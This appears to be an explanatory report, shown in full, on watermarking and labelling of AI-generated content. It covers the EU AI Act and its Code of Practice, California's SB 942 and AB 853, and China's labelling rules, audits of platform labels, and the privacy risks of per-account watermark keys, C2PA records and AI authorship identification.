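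*Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026) proposes an image watermark meant to resist attackers who can query the detector. A watermark could also contain a digital signature that anyone could check but only the provider could create. Gowal and colleagues want to work toward this and expect to need longer messages. Common digital signatures are several hundred bits long, while SynthID-O's watermark holds 136 bits, and a longer message is harder to keep both invisible and readable after edits.

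For now, companies mostly restrict access to their detectors. In October 2025, only trusted testers could use Google's image detection service. Aaronson complains that Google has been "stingy" with its text detector, which makes it of little use to colleagues who want to know whether students are cheating. In December 2026, Anthropic offered its text detector as a private preview to regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations, European civil society groups and some businesses.

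The printer manufacturers also restricted access to their decoder, but Xerox's code had no secret key, so once EFF published it, anyone could imitate it or read it on old pages. Google published the design of SynthID-Text in 2024, but a reader of that paper still cannot detect Claude's watermark without Anthropic's key. If the key leaked, Anthropic could use a new one for future text, whereas printers already in offices kept producing the same code. But as with Canon's cameras, a new key would not restore trust in anything that appeared to predate the leak.

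The lack of a key also meant that printer owners and the Pokémon card collectors could check the evidence themselves. A student whose university finds Claude's watermark in an essay cannot do the same, because Anthropic's list of eligible users includes educational organisations but not individual writers. To challenge the result, the student would have to persuade the university or another eligible organisation to repeat the test.

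## Laws that require AI output to be marked, 2024 to 2026

Anthropic and several other AI companies began to watermark text to comply with the EU's AI Act of 2024, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026). The Act has required providers of new generative AI systems to mark their output since 2 August 2026. California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day, and China's labelling rules date from 2025. The requirements of these laws are public, unlike the arrangement between the central banks and printer manufacturers, which they never announced.

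### The European duty

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to ensure that their systems' outputs "are marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The requirement covers text, images, audio and video. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. The Act's preamble lists watermarks, metadata, cryptographic proof of origin, logging and fingerprints as possible methods, but the Act does not prescribe one.

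Article 50(2) requires the mark to show that AI produced or altered the content, but not to identify the customer or even the provider.

The preamble excludes systems that mainly help with standard editing or do not substantially change what the user supplied. *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) lists spellchecking, grammar correction and format conversion among the examples in the European Commission's draft guidelines. The exclusion fits the limits of text watermarks, which are weak when an AI changes only a few words.

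Article 50(4) is a separate rule for "deployers", the businesses and other organisations that use an AI system. They must visibly label deepfakes, which are realistic AI images, audio or video that people could mistake for real recordings. They must also label some AI text published on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. The Act generally exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

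Systems that entered the market on or after 2 August 2026 had to comply with the marking duty immediately, while an amendment called the Digital Omnibus gave older systems until 2 December. Most generators in use in August were older systems, so studies from that summer or autumn cannot show how well companies comply now that the grace period has ended.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to *EU AI Act* by the law firm Faegre Drinker. The Commission approved the text of its guidelines only on 20 July, less than two weeks before the duty began. It explained in *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) that formal adoption would have to wait for the translations.

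### What the Code of Practice adds

On 10 June 2026, the European Commission published a Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, that gives companies more practical detail. The code is voluntary, according to the Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page. A company that does not sign has the same legal duty but, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, must show that its own approach is equally good.

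The European Commission lists 95 signatories to the section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs. Adobe, Midjourney, Stability AI and xAI are not on the list.

Because no single technique meets all four legal requirements, the Code generally calls for two layers of marking. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) describes them as signed and time-stamped metadata plus a watermark. The watermark may survive a screenshot that drops the metadata. A forger who copies the watermark onto a real photograph cannot sign the metadata without the provider's key. One layer is enough for a closed physical product, and for plain text, which cannot carry metadata.

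Text of fewer than 200 tokens, roughly 150 words, needs no watermark. Kalina Bontcheva, a professor of text analytics who co-chaired the drafting, told Euractiv that watermarking harms quality only in very short texts and that the drafters had discussed the threshold with major providers. But the detector that Nemecek and colleagues tested missed most 200-token passages, so a company could mark a 200-token answer in line with the Code and still fail to recognise it.

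The Code also describes fingerprinting, which keeps a compact description of each output, and logging, which records each generation. According to Freshfields, the first draft required both "where necessary", but the final version makes them optional. A detailed log could link an output to a customer even if the mark contained no name.

The Code also encourages companies to add further details about a file's origin to its metadata "without including privacy-sensitive or business-sensitive information", according to a passage quoted by IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. If such information is strictly necessary, or the user asks for it, including it must comply with data protection law, and the Code encourages companies to store it separately from the statement that AI made the file. This advice does not forbid a provider from including an account number.

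Signatories also promise, as far as feasible, not to intentionally remove existing metadata from marked files that users give their systems to transform. Their terms of service must prohibit users from intentionally removing metadata from AI output.

### Access to detectors

Under the Code, every provider must offer a way to detect its own marks, generally for free. A provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for heavy use if its costs are substantial, but police, regulators, media organisations, fact-checkers, independent researchers and civil society groups always get free, unlimited use. The detector must not keep the files that people submit.

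Wilson Sonsini says the detector is intended for ordinary users, among others. Anthropic's private preview of its text detector is closed to individual writers, so it seems to serve a narrower group.

A fact-checker who does not know which company's AI made a picture currently has to try each company's detector. This is slow, and it increases the risk of a false alarm. If 20 detectors each wrongly flag 0.1% of unmarked pictures, and their errors are independent, at least one will wrongly flag about 2% of unmarked pictures (1 − 0.999²⁰).

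The Code therefore requires interoperable detection by 2 February 2027. Companies can use a common interface that sends each query to the right detector, run a shared detector, or put a publicly readable "signpost" in the content that shows which detector to use. They can also propose an equally good alternative. A common interface saves time but does not reduce the false alarms if it still consults all 20 detectors. A signpost would avoid most of those queries, but being publicly readable may make it easier to remove or imitate.

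Garina points out that no widely accepted benchmarks exist for any of this, so providers will at first use their own tests to meet the requirement to prove their marks reliable.

### California's rules for AI providers and platforms

California's legislature passed the AI Transparency Act (SB 942) in 2024. It applies to providers whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. It covers images, video and audio but, unlike the European law, not text.

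California law requires a provider to offer a free detection tool and let users add a visible label. The provider must also put a hidden disclosure in everything its system generates and, as far as feasible, make it extremely difficult to remove. *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, says the disclosure contains the names of the provider and the system, and the time and date. It omits the unique identifier that the statute also requires.

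That identifier makes California's disclosure more like a printer code than the European mark is. A number unique to each picture does not reveal who requested it, but a provider that recorded which account received each number could look up the customer, as a distributor can look up the buyer of a printer.

In October 2025 the governor approved the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025), or AB 853, which postponed the start of the Act from January to August 2026 and extended it to other companies. From 1 January 2027, search engines and social media, file-sharing and mass messaging platforms with more than two million monthly users must check the content they distribute for standard origin data. They must tell users when reliable data shows that AI or a camera produced the content, and let users inspect that data. As far as is technically feasible, they may not knowingly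 strip origin data or digital signatures.

From 2027, websites that offer AI models for download may not knowingly provide a generative AI system that does not add the hidden disclosures.

The penalty is $5,000 per violation. For providers, platforms and camera makers, each day counts as a separate violation, so a violation that lasted a year would cost about $1.8 million. The state's Attorney General, city attorneys and county counsels can sue.

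### What California requires of cameras and phones

The rules for cameras, phones and voice recorders begin on 1 January 2028 and cover only devices that a manufacturer first produces for sale in the state from that date. The manufacturer must give users the option to include a hidden disclosure with three kinds of information:

- the manufacturer's name
- the device's name and version number
- the time and date of the recording

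The items AB 853 requires do not include a serial number. A name and version number normally identify a model, so every device of that model would produce the same disclosure apart from the time. But AB 853 does not forbid the manufacturer from adding a serial number.

The device must add the disclosure by default. The law calls the disclosure an option, which implies that users can turn it off, but it does not explain how. An earlier version, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed in July 2025, would have required manufacturers to include an opt-out in their standard camera app, tell users about the settings when they first recorded something, and show an indicator whenever the device added origin data. The final law has none of these requirements, so a manufacturer could put the switch deep in a menu, and many owners might never learn that it exists.

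Another gap is that AB 853's definition of "personal provenance data" excludes anything inside a digital signature. The definition otherwise includes information about a unique device that someone could reasonably associate with a user. The ban on stripping signatures would therefore require platforms to keep, where feasible, even signatures that let a stranger tell which pictures came from the same camera. Google's one-time certificates avoid this problem, but the law does not require manufacturers to use them.

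### Provider codes and content numbers in China

China's *Measures for the Identification of AI-Generated and Synthetic Content* took effect on 1 September 2025. They require providers to add visible labels to many kinds of AI output and a hidden label to the file's metadata. The hidden label must state that the content is synthetic, give the provider's name or code, and include a number for the content. The rules encourage watermarks but do not require them.

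Platforms must check the metadata of uploaded files. If they find a hidden label, they tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If they find none but the uploader declares that AI made the content, they label it as possibly AI-generated. They can also label content as suspected of being AI-generated when they detect other signs of AI.

A user may ask for output without the visible label. The provider can agree if the user accepts responsibility for labelling it, but must then keep additional logs for at least six months, including information about who received the output.

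### How the laws differ from the printer arrangement

| | Printer codes | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | No known law; arrangement between central banks and manufacturers | AI Act, Article 50(2) | SB 942 and AB 853 | Measures of 2025 |
| Publicity | Little known until 2004 | Published law and Code | Published law, but no required notice to camera users | Published rules |
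| What is encoded | Serial number, often date and time | That AI made or altered the content | AI output: provider, system, date, time and unique identifier. Cameras: maker, device name and version, date and time | That AI made the content, provider's name or code, content number |
| Who can read it | Police and central banks with BITMAP; since 2005 anyone, for Xerox DocuColor pages | Under the Code, anyone with the provider's detector | Anyone with the provider's free tool; from 2027 also platform users | Anyone who can open the metadata |
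| Whether users can refuse | Only by choosing an unmarked printer or avoiding colour | No, if the system is covered | AI output: no. Cameras: apparently yes | Hidden label: no. Visible label: yes, on request |
| Who supervises | No known public supervisor | National market surveillance authorities | Attorney General, city attorneys and county counsels | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies |

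None of the three laws requires a mark that identifies the user or device, although the numbers in the Californian and Chinese marks could be traced to an account if the provider keeps the necessary records. Under all three laws, authorities can punish companies that break the rules, and the European and Californian laws also give the public tools for reading the marks.

However, because the rules are public, anyone who plans to deceive people with an AI video can find out which companies mark their output, whereas many counterfeiters probably did not know about the printer dots. The laws' success therefore depends much more than the dots' success did on how easily such a person can find a tool that does not mark its output.

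### Image generators that leave no mark

In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) measured how many image generators marked their output before the European duty began. They chose 50 popular systems from search results, Apple's App Store and Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. They asked each system for a picture of a PhD student and for a deepfake, typically of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. Then they examined the files and read the companies' documentation and code.

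Only 19 of the 50 systems, or 38%, used machine-readable marking. Twelve used metadata and eight used invisible watermarks, including one that used both. The researchers could test only for watermarks with public detectors, so they may have missed some that companies had not disclosed.

Systems from companies that built their own models and offered them directly to users were much more likely than the rest to mark their images. Eight of these ten systems did so, compared with two of the ten on Hugging Face. Marks were often missing when another company reused a model. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs both provided watermarking software, but the researchers found no watermark in images from many apps that used their models.

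An earlier version of the study, *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025), explains that a programmer who has the code may need to disable only one line to switch off such a watermark. By contrast, Tuohey warned that disabling a printer's dots would probably break the machine.

The few manufacturers behind the tracing system made every colour copier in the world, so anyone who wanted to copy a banknote in colour had to use one of their machines. But anyone with a suitable computer can run an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the numbers that determine its behaviour. A downloaded copy of the model keeps working whatever the developer later decides or the law requires.

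### Where the laws reach open-weight models

The AI Act does not exempt open-source systems from marking. But Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that Article 50(2) applies to providers of systems, such as apps or websites, and not to companies that supply only the underlying model. If a developer publishes a model without an app, and someone runs it at home to make pictures for personal use, the developer may have no duty to mark the pictures, and the home user probably has none either.

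If a small company builds an app around the model, that company becomes responsible for marking the output. Rijsbosch and colleagues think this could put the burden on thousands of small developers instead of the few companies that make advanced models. Those few could build a watermark into the model itself, which would cover every app that used the model and be harder to switch off, and they could enforce its use through licences. The final Code, however, softened its requirements for marking at the level of the model.

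California's rule for download sites is meant to stop the distribution of AI systems that do not mark their output, at a point where fewer companies are involved. It may lead the largest sites to reject systems that have no marking at all. But it applies only when a site knowingly offers a system that does not add disclosures, and it cannot stop users from disabling the mark after they download a system. People can also use a site abroad that ignores Californian law.

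European regulators face a similar difficulty with ordinary apps. Of the 40 systems that Rijsbosch and colleagues chose from Google and the App Store, only three had a provider in the EU. The AI Act applies to foreign providers when people in the EU use their output, but collecting a fine from a small app developer on another continent will be difficult.

Even so, the largest services probably produce most AI pictures and text, so marking their output can cover a lot of material that people share without trying to deceive anyone. Whether viewers benefit depends on the platforms where that material appears.

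### Whether platforms keep and show the marks

The AI Act generally does not treat a platform as a deployer just because it distributes other people's AI content. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to reduce serious risks to elections, public health and fundamental rights, and lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one possible measure.

For *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* (March 2026), the news site Indicator posted more than 200 AI images and videos on five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled the most, at 67% each. YouTube labelled about half and TikTok about a third, while Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images.

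*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test, run on 21 September. The researchers used ten AI tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street, and posted them on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. After 24 hours, they checked which posts had a label.

| Platform | Labelled | Uploaded | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 | 17 | 82% |
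| TikTok | 10 | 17 | 59% |
| X | 7 | 17 | 41% |
| YouTube | 5 | 8 | 63% |
| **Total** | **36** | **59** | **61%** |

Fifteen of the 17 files had machine-readable marks that the researchers could find with free tools, so missing marks cannot explain most of the platforms' failures. TikTok and YouTube labelled none of the OpenAI files they received, although these had metadata, a signed record and a watermark. X labelled neither of the two Adobe files, and TikTok labelled only one.

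Instagram's result was far better than in March, but the two tests used different files and tools, so it is hard to tell how much Instagram improved. Instagram and YouTube also place some labels only in the post's description, which viewers have to open, so the labels are easy to miss.

The researchers then downloaded the posts where they could and looked for the marks again. The platforms had stripped most of them, but Google's and OpenAI's verification tools could still recognise the files those tools covered. This supports the Code's requirement for two layers of marking. Only TikTok consistently added new metadata to show that it had labelled a post. The large platforms will have to change how they handle marks from January 2027, when California's ban on knowingly stripping origin data will apply to them.

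A test with fresh, unaltered files is relatively easy for a platform. To study real users' posts, Rijsbosch and colleagues also collected 10,722 posts and had experts examine a random 500 of them. Among 400 posts found with search terms such as "flood", "war" and "trump", the experts identified 43 deepfakes. Only 14 of these (33%) had a platform label.

Because the sample contained so few deepfakes, the true share with labels could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 48%. Even at 48%, most deepfakes on these subjects would have had no label. The experts also judged by eye and counted only posts with clear signs of AI or other manipulation, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes. The deepfakes in the sample with available view counts had a median of 160,000 views.

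The detectors that companies offer to the public were not much better in the first weeks of the new laws. In August, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS tested them for *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*. Indicator reported that it found detectors for only six of 13 companies and fooled all but one of those detectors. Older systems had until December to comply with the European duty, but California already required large providers to offer a detection tool.

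### What a missing mark means

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a signed record as "evidence of provenance when present and silent when absent". An image in which no mark is found may be a photograph, or it may come from a generator that adds none. It may also have lost its metadata in an upload, someone may have removed the watermark, or the viewer may have used the wrong company's detector. A text passage may also be too short or too predictable for a watermark to be detected.

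A missing label is weak evidence that people made something, and its strength depends on how much AI content gets labelled. Imagine 1,000 realistic pictures of a flood, of which 200 are AI-generated. If the platform labels 33% of the AI pictures and never labels a real one, 66 pictures get a label and 934 do not. The unlabelled group still contains 134 AI pictures, or 14%, so the missing label has reduced the chance that a picture is fake only from 20% to 14%. If the platform labelled 61%, as in the upload test, the chance would fall to about 9%. (The 1,000 pictures are invented.)

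These averages are too optimistic for pictures made to deceive, because their makers have a reason to choose a tool that doesn't mark its output or to remove the mark. Viewers may still take a missing mark as a sign that a picture is real. Some of the studies that Rijsbosch and colleagues review found that labeling some AI content can make people more likely to believe misleading AI content that is unlabeled.

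Susser and colleagues explain that platforms could discourage people from removing signed records by treating any file without one as suspicious, but only if tools marked human-made content as well as AI output. The camera rule in California's AB 853 is a step toward marking both. Consumer Reports supported the bill partly because it would allow people to mark authentic recordings.

A missing record will not mean much for many years, even in California. The rule does not cover older phones and cameras, and nobody can add a trustworthy record of capture to a photograph taken in 2015. Users may also turn the feature off for good reasons, such as protecting a source.

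### The case for the laws and the case against

Supporters of these laws argue that people can no longer tell AI content from authentic recordings. The California Initiative on Technology and Democracy, which sponsored AB 853, pointed to scams, sexual images made without consent and political disinformation. A politician can also dismiss a genuine recording as fake. Marks on AI output do little to prevent this, since the politician can claim that somebody removed the mark. A signed record from a camera would help more.

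A second argument for these laws is that companies did not do enough voluntarily. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's Act, told Indicator that its March audit showed nobody could take the companies' voluntary commitments seriously. Commercial incentives help to explain why companies did so little. *AI Watermarking* (2026) cites a survey in which 30% of ChatGPT users said they would stop using it if OpenAI watermarked its output. A law reduces the risk of losing customers because it binds competitors too. This is one of the best arguments for a law, although it is weaker when customers can switch to an open-weight model whose output is unmarked.

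The Consumer Technology Association, an industry group, opposed AB 853 because it would impose duties before the tools and standards were ready. Some evidence supports this, since the European Code began without common benchmarks and Indicator fooled nearly all the detectors it found. But the objection is much weaker for platforms that fail to read standard metadata in an untouched file. Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that platforms "have the talent to implement C2PA tomorrow" and lacked only the will.

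Other critics fear that watermarks make AI writing worse, but Google's test on Gemini users suggests this is a poor reason to reject the European rule. The burden on small businesses is a more serious concern, because a small app developer may depend entirely on its model supplier to add a watermark but remains legally responsible if the supplier does not.

Labels can also harm honest users of AI. Some studies in the review by Rijsbosch and colleagues found that people engage less with labelled posts and may be less willing to believe true statements in them. A charity that illustrates accurate health advice with an AI picture could lose readers by following the rules, and so have a reason to look for a tool that adds no mark.

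## Whether AI marks can be used to trace people, 2025 to 2026

An AI watermark can show that a machine helped to write an anonymous letter without showing who asked it to. Anthropic states that Claude's watermark carries no identifying information and that nobody can trace it to a specific person, organisation or chat. Whether a provider can make that promise depends on how it assigns its secret keys, and users cannot see how it does this.

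### One key for everyone or one for each account

If all customers share a key, the detector finds the same kind of pattern in all their texts and cannot distinguish one customer's text from another's. Anthropic refers to "our key" and says that neither the watermark nor the key would let anyone recover information about a user, which implies that its customers share a single key.

A provider could instead give each account its own key. If it generates Alice's letter with her key, the letter scores high when the detector uses that key but looks unmarked when the detector uses Bob's, because his key gives the same words unrelated scores. The watermark is still zero-bit, since it contains no account number. But if the provider keeps a list of which key belongs to whom, it can find Alice by testing the letter with every key.

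A short letter might match several customers. In the earlier green-list example, where 65% of a text's 200 tokens were green, about 110 in 10 million unmarked texts would score as high by chance. Testing Alice's letter with a million other customers' keys would therefore produce about 11 false matches. If the letter had 400 tokens and the same share of green ones, its z-score would rise from 4.2 to 6, and the provider could expect only one false match in about a thousand such searches. Around 300 unedited words could thus be enough to pick out one customer in a million. (More predictable text would have to be longer.)

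Outsiders might be able to check part of this with a test like Desyatirikov's audit, which measured which fruit Claude favoured after a particular row of digits. That preference should depend on the key. If two customers ran the same prompts on the same model and found the same preferences, the provider would probably be using one key for both. The test could not rule out that the provider had given separate keys to a few selected accounts.

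### Telling 16 users apart

Aremu, Zhang and Lukas (2026), in *Watermarking Should Be Treated as a Monitoring Primitive*, measured how much separate keys would reveal. They tested nine text watermarks, including SynthID-Text, and three image watermarks, all zero-bit. They simulated up to 16 users, each with a separate key, and gave them all the same prompts so that nobody could identify a user by subject matter.

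An "internal observer", such as the provider or police working with it, has the detectors and the list of keys. For each text or image, the observer ran every user's detector and picked the user whose detector gave the highest score. It named that user only if the score passed a threshold that 1% of outputs made with other keys would also pass. With 16 users, the observer named the right one for at least 96% of outputs, whichever watermark the users had.

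A watermark that its provider describes as zero-bit may therefore not be anonymous. But the experiment does not show that attribution would work as well among millions of accounts. At a 1% false positive rate, about 10,000 of a million wrong keys would pass the threshold, so a large provider would need a much stricter threshold and, for text, longer passages.

An "external observer" has no keys or detectors. It collects outputs that it knows came from particular users, trains an ordinary classification program on them, and uses it to attribute new outputs to users. Aremu and colleagues tried this with the green-list watermark for text and, for images, with Tree-Ring, which hides its pattern in the starting noise.

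With 16 users, random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. After training on 4,000 outputs from each user, the program named the right user for 73.0% of texts and 91.0% of images. For text, the right user was among its top three choices 90.0% of the time. When the outputs had no watermark, or when all users shared one key, accuracy fell to near chance. This is good evidence that the program had learned the differences between the keys rather than something else about the outputs.

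The program could learn them because each key produces its own pattern of word choices. Alice's key might make "grey" more likely than "overcast" after the word "and", while Bob's key does the opposite. With enough examples, a program can learn these patterns without knowing the key.

Few people publish enough AI text to be traced this way. Someone who posted one text a day would need nearly 11 years to reach 4,000 texts. With 100 texts per user, the smallest training set, accuracy was 11.3%. A company or news site could publish thousands of AI texts, so an observer might be able to recognise an organisation's account long before an individual's.

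The Tree-Ring result may also be higher than it would be in ordinary use, because the users' marks differed in radius and shape as well as in their random seeds. Aremu and colleagues did not test whether the outsider could still recognise users after someone had paraphrased the text or edited the picture. They also did not try the attack on SynthID-Text. They expect it to work less well on watermarks that leave the model's overall word probabilities unchanged. SynthID-Text should also be harder to learn because it uses four preceding tokens instead of one, and a given sequence of four seldom recurs.

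An outsider may want to find only one person's writing. For this, the researchers trained a program to recognise one of the 16 users. It found all 100 of that user's test texts but also wrongly flagged 48 of the 1,500 texts from the others, or 3.2%. If a government ran such a program on 100,000 anonymous posts, of which an activist had written 100, it would flag the activist's 100 posts and about 3,200 by other people. Only about 3% of the flagged posts would be the activist's. (The government and the posts are invented.)

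### Names and habits in signed records

Signed records can hold far more details about a person than a watermark can. According to AI Frontiers' *AI content must now carry a label*, neither the European nor the Californian law names C2PA, but the standard is the leading way to comply with both. Privacy problems in C2PA records therefore affect people who make AI pictures as well as photographers.

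The human rights organisation WITNESS examined these problems in *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, which it launched in Geneva on 8 July 2026. WITNESS considers provenance records necessary for restoring trust in media, but warns that governments and companies could use them to identify and monitor people. About thirty experts reviewed the work, which describes seven hypothetical scenarios.

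Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026) quotes at length a scenario about a documentary filmmaker who gives her name and email address when she installs her editing software. By default, the software adds her account details to every file she exports, and she has never opened the advanced menu where this can be turned off. She films managers confronting workers who are trying to organise and sends the clip anonymously to a press freedom group abroad, but the file contains her name.

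At least one major product has a safer default. In Adobe's photo editor Lightroom, the option to attach a name, social media handle and list of edits is off unless the user turns it on, as Desai explained in *Early access Content Authenticity Initiative*. But a photographer can turn it on for every export and later forget about it. Adobe's *Add Content Credentials* says the "Producer" field contains the name on the user's Adobe account, and warns that records published to Adobe's public cloud are less private because they may appear when people search for similar content.

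A file can help to identify someone even if it doesn't contain their name. WITNESS describes a state that collects an activist photographer's signed pictures over several months and uses their times and locations to map the photographer's movements, which can work even if none of the pictures is sensitive on its own.

In another scenario, a human rights group removes its name from footage of war crimes to protect its staff. The file's record still identifies the software that produced it, and the group has used the same software for videos published under its own name. Few other people in the region use that software, so the state can trace the footage to the group. The risk falls as more people adopt the software, but a group working in a small area may be identifiable for years.

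Viewers can also leave traces, for example when a tool checks for revoked certificates. Signing a file may create a similar record, such as when the software requests a time-stamp. WITNESS points out that the C2PA standard does not require tools to tell people about these records or ask for their consent. Marks & Clerk's *When AI transparency tools might endanger human rights* describes a related scenario in which someone loses a job opportunity for having verified content that a government disliked.

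WITNESS is also concerned about governments that make identity compulsory. A country could require journalists to register with a national authority before their work could carry a valid record. This would need no change to the C2PA standard, which already lets people attach their identity voluntarily. An earlier WITNESS presentation, *Harms modelling in the C2PA*, listed such laws among the possible abuses.

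C2PA's *Initial Adoption Assessment* lists the danger that police could combine C2PA data with other records to infer criminal intent. C2PA responds in *Due Diligence Actions* that its system requires no sensitive information, allows anonymous and pseudonymous signatures, and lets users remove details from a record. It also advises developers to prevent accidental disclosure.

These are good answers to the filmmaker's problem, since a careful company can leave her name out. They do less for the journalist whose government demands a name, because an optional field stops protecting people once someone with power over them makes it compulsory.

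### Whether users should be able to refuse a mark

In *Watermarking & generative AI*, the digital rights group Access Now objects to both compulsory marks and marks that name people. It argues that nobody should have to reveal personal information to third parties to use generative AI, because authorities could use that information to identify dissidents or whistleblowers. It considers a mark that names only the AI model less dangerous but still potentially harmful. For example, a dyslexic person who uses ChatGPT to make their writing clearer could face discrimination because a label attributes the text to AI.

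Access Now therefore wants users to choose whether their output carries a mark, and whether that mark identifies them or the model. The European law meets part of this demand, since its mark need not name anyone, but users cannot refuse it. Letting them refuse would defeat much of the law's purpose, because someone making a deceptive video would decline the mark. A rule that bars schools and employers from treating a watermark as proof of cheating might be a better remedy for the dyslexic writer.

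European data protection law gives some protection against marks that identify users. The General Data Protection Regulation, which replaced the 1995 directive that Frattini cited in his answer on printer dots, treats a number as personal data, even without a name, if somebody can reasonably link it to a person. A provider that holds a list linking keys to accounts would therefore have difficulty arguing that the keys are not personal data. The regulation also limits companies to the data they need for a stated purpose. A provider can show that AI wrote a text without identifying the customer, so it would need another reason to identify them, such as investigating abuse.

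The European Code of Practice's advice on privacy-sensitive metadata might not apply to separate watermark keys, because they add nothing to the metadata. Aremu and colleagues note that the Code also limits the purpose, access and data retention of detection services, and that California restricts the disclosure and retention of personal provenance data. They want such rules to also cover tracing output to accounts, including who may authorise it, how often it may be done, and how an affected user can contest it.

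These protections also depend on where a person lives. Anthropic applies its watermark worldwide because it does not yet have a durable way to limit it by region. A dissident outside Europe may therefore have the European mark in her text without being covered by European data protection law.

### Account records that need no mark

Aremu and colleagues discuss the objection that watermarks add little to surveillance because AI providers already record who sent each request. A US court case shows how investigators can use such records.

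The Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School (Stanford CIS, 2025) described what Forbes had called the first known federal search warrant asking OpenAI for user data. Homeland Security investigators were looking for the administrator of several websites that hosted child sexual abuse material. The administrator told an undercover agent that he used ChatGPT, and described particular prompts and parts of the answers. The government then sought a warrant for data about the user who had entered those prompts. According to Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts*, the prompts seemed unrelated to the alleged crimes.

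The investigators started with text and asked OpenAI for the matching account, as they would with a watermark that identified the customer. The government later arrested a suspect, but the published description of the case does not say that OpenAI's data identified him. Stanford CIS (2026) contrasts this case with an FBI warrant to xAI, where the investigators already knew the suspect and wanted his prompts to the Grok chatbot.

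In Winston & Strawn's *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence* (2025), Diggs, a former US attorney, predicted many more warrants like the one to OpenAI. Government requests of all kinds are rising fast, according to the companies' figures. The table combines two editions of OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data*, newer figures from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, and a report by Anthropic. Content requests are for what users wrote and the answers they received, while non-content requests are for other account data.

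| Company and period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

The total number of requests to OpenAI rose from 71 in the second half of 2024 to 794 in the first half of 2026, which is still very small for a service with hundreds of millions of users. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 content requests and 146 of 224 non-content requests. Anthropic provided data for both of its content requests but for only 7 of the 20 others. The figures do not show how many requests began, like the one in Maine, with a text whose author the police did not know.

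OpenAI (2026) also answers valid requests for user data from private parties in civil cases, and says it notifies users first where legally possible and appropriate. In 2005, Ramasastry worried that private litigants would use printer dots in a similar way.

Courts can also make a company keep or hand over more data than it wants to. In 2025, a court ordered OpenAI to keep all ChatGPT logs indefinitely, including chats users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case (Belanger, 2025, *Judge denies creating “mass surveillance program” harming all ChatGPT users*). That November, the court ordered the company to give 20 million conversations to the New York Times and other plaintiffs. OpenAI objected that it knew of no other court that had ordered personal information to be handed over on this scale (quoted in Willison, 2025).

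Account records therefore threaten most users' anonymity more than watermarks do today. But a separate watermark key for each account would add to that threat. OpenAI's *Law Enforcement Policy* (2025) requires law enforcement requests to identify the account unambiguously. An investigator who has only an anonymous leaflet cannot do this, but could if a detector matched the leaflet to an account's key.

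A provider that deletes chats after 30 days could still keep each customer's key. Once the chat was deleted, the provider could no longer find the leaflet by searching its logs, but it could use the key to test the leaflet years later, even if the leaflet were the only surviving copy of the text. At 32 bytes for each customer's key and account number, a list of a million customers would take up 32 megabytes, which is small enough to keep indefinitely.

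### Recognising an author from unmarked words

Some writers could still be identified by their style even if every mark and log were removed. In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper gave Claude Opus 4.7 a 125-word passage from an unpublished column about a television series, and it named her as the most likely author. She writes in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that she used a private mode with no stored information about her. A friend got the same answer on his own computer. ChatGPT and Gemini each named a different well-known writer.

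Claude also recognised Piper from a school progress report, a film review, and a college application essay she wrote 15 years earlier. With her fantasy novel, it needed about 500 words to identify her. The columnist Megan McArdle repeated the test with her own unpublished fiction. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026) quotes her finding that Claude needed 1,441 words of one novel and 1,132 of another.

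Both women have published a great deal under their own names, so a model has plenty of text to compare. Stevens (2026), in *Claude knows who you are*, reports that Claude also reliably identified him, although he considers himself a very minor internet figure. But Mills, in *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous*, found that current AI could not identify him, despite his more than ten years of blogging. Claude also failed to identify Piper's friends who had published little, but when she tested messages by one of them, it wrongly named two other members of the same chat group.

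Such a mistake could help someone hunting for a source, because it points to the right circle of friends. It could also lead an employer to punish the wrong person. Piper found that the reasons Claude gave for its correct guesses were often nonsense, so an accused person could not learn much by asking the model to explain its guess.

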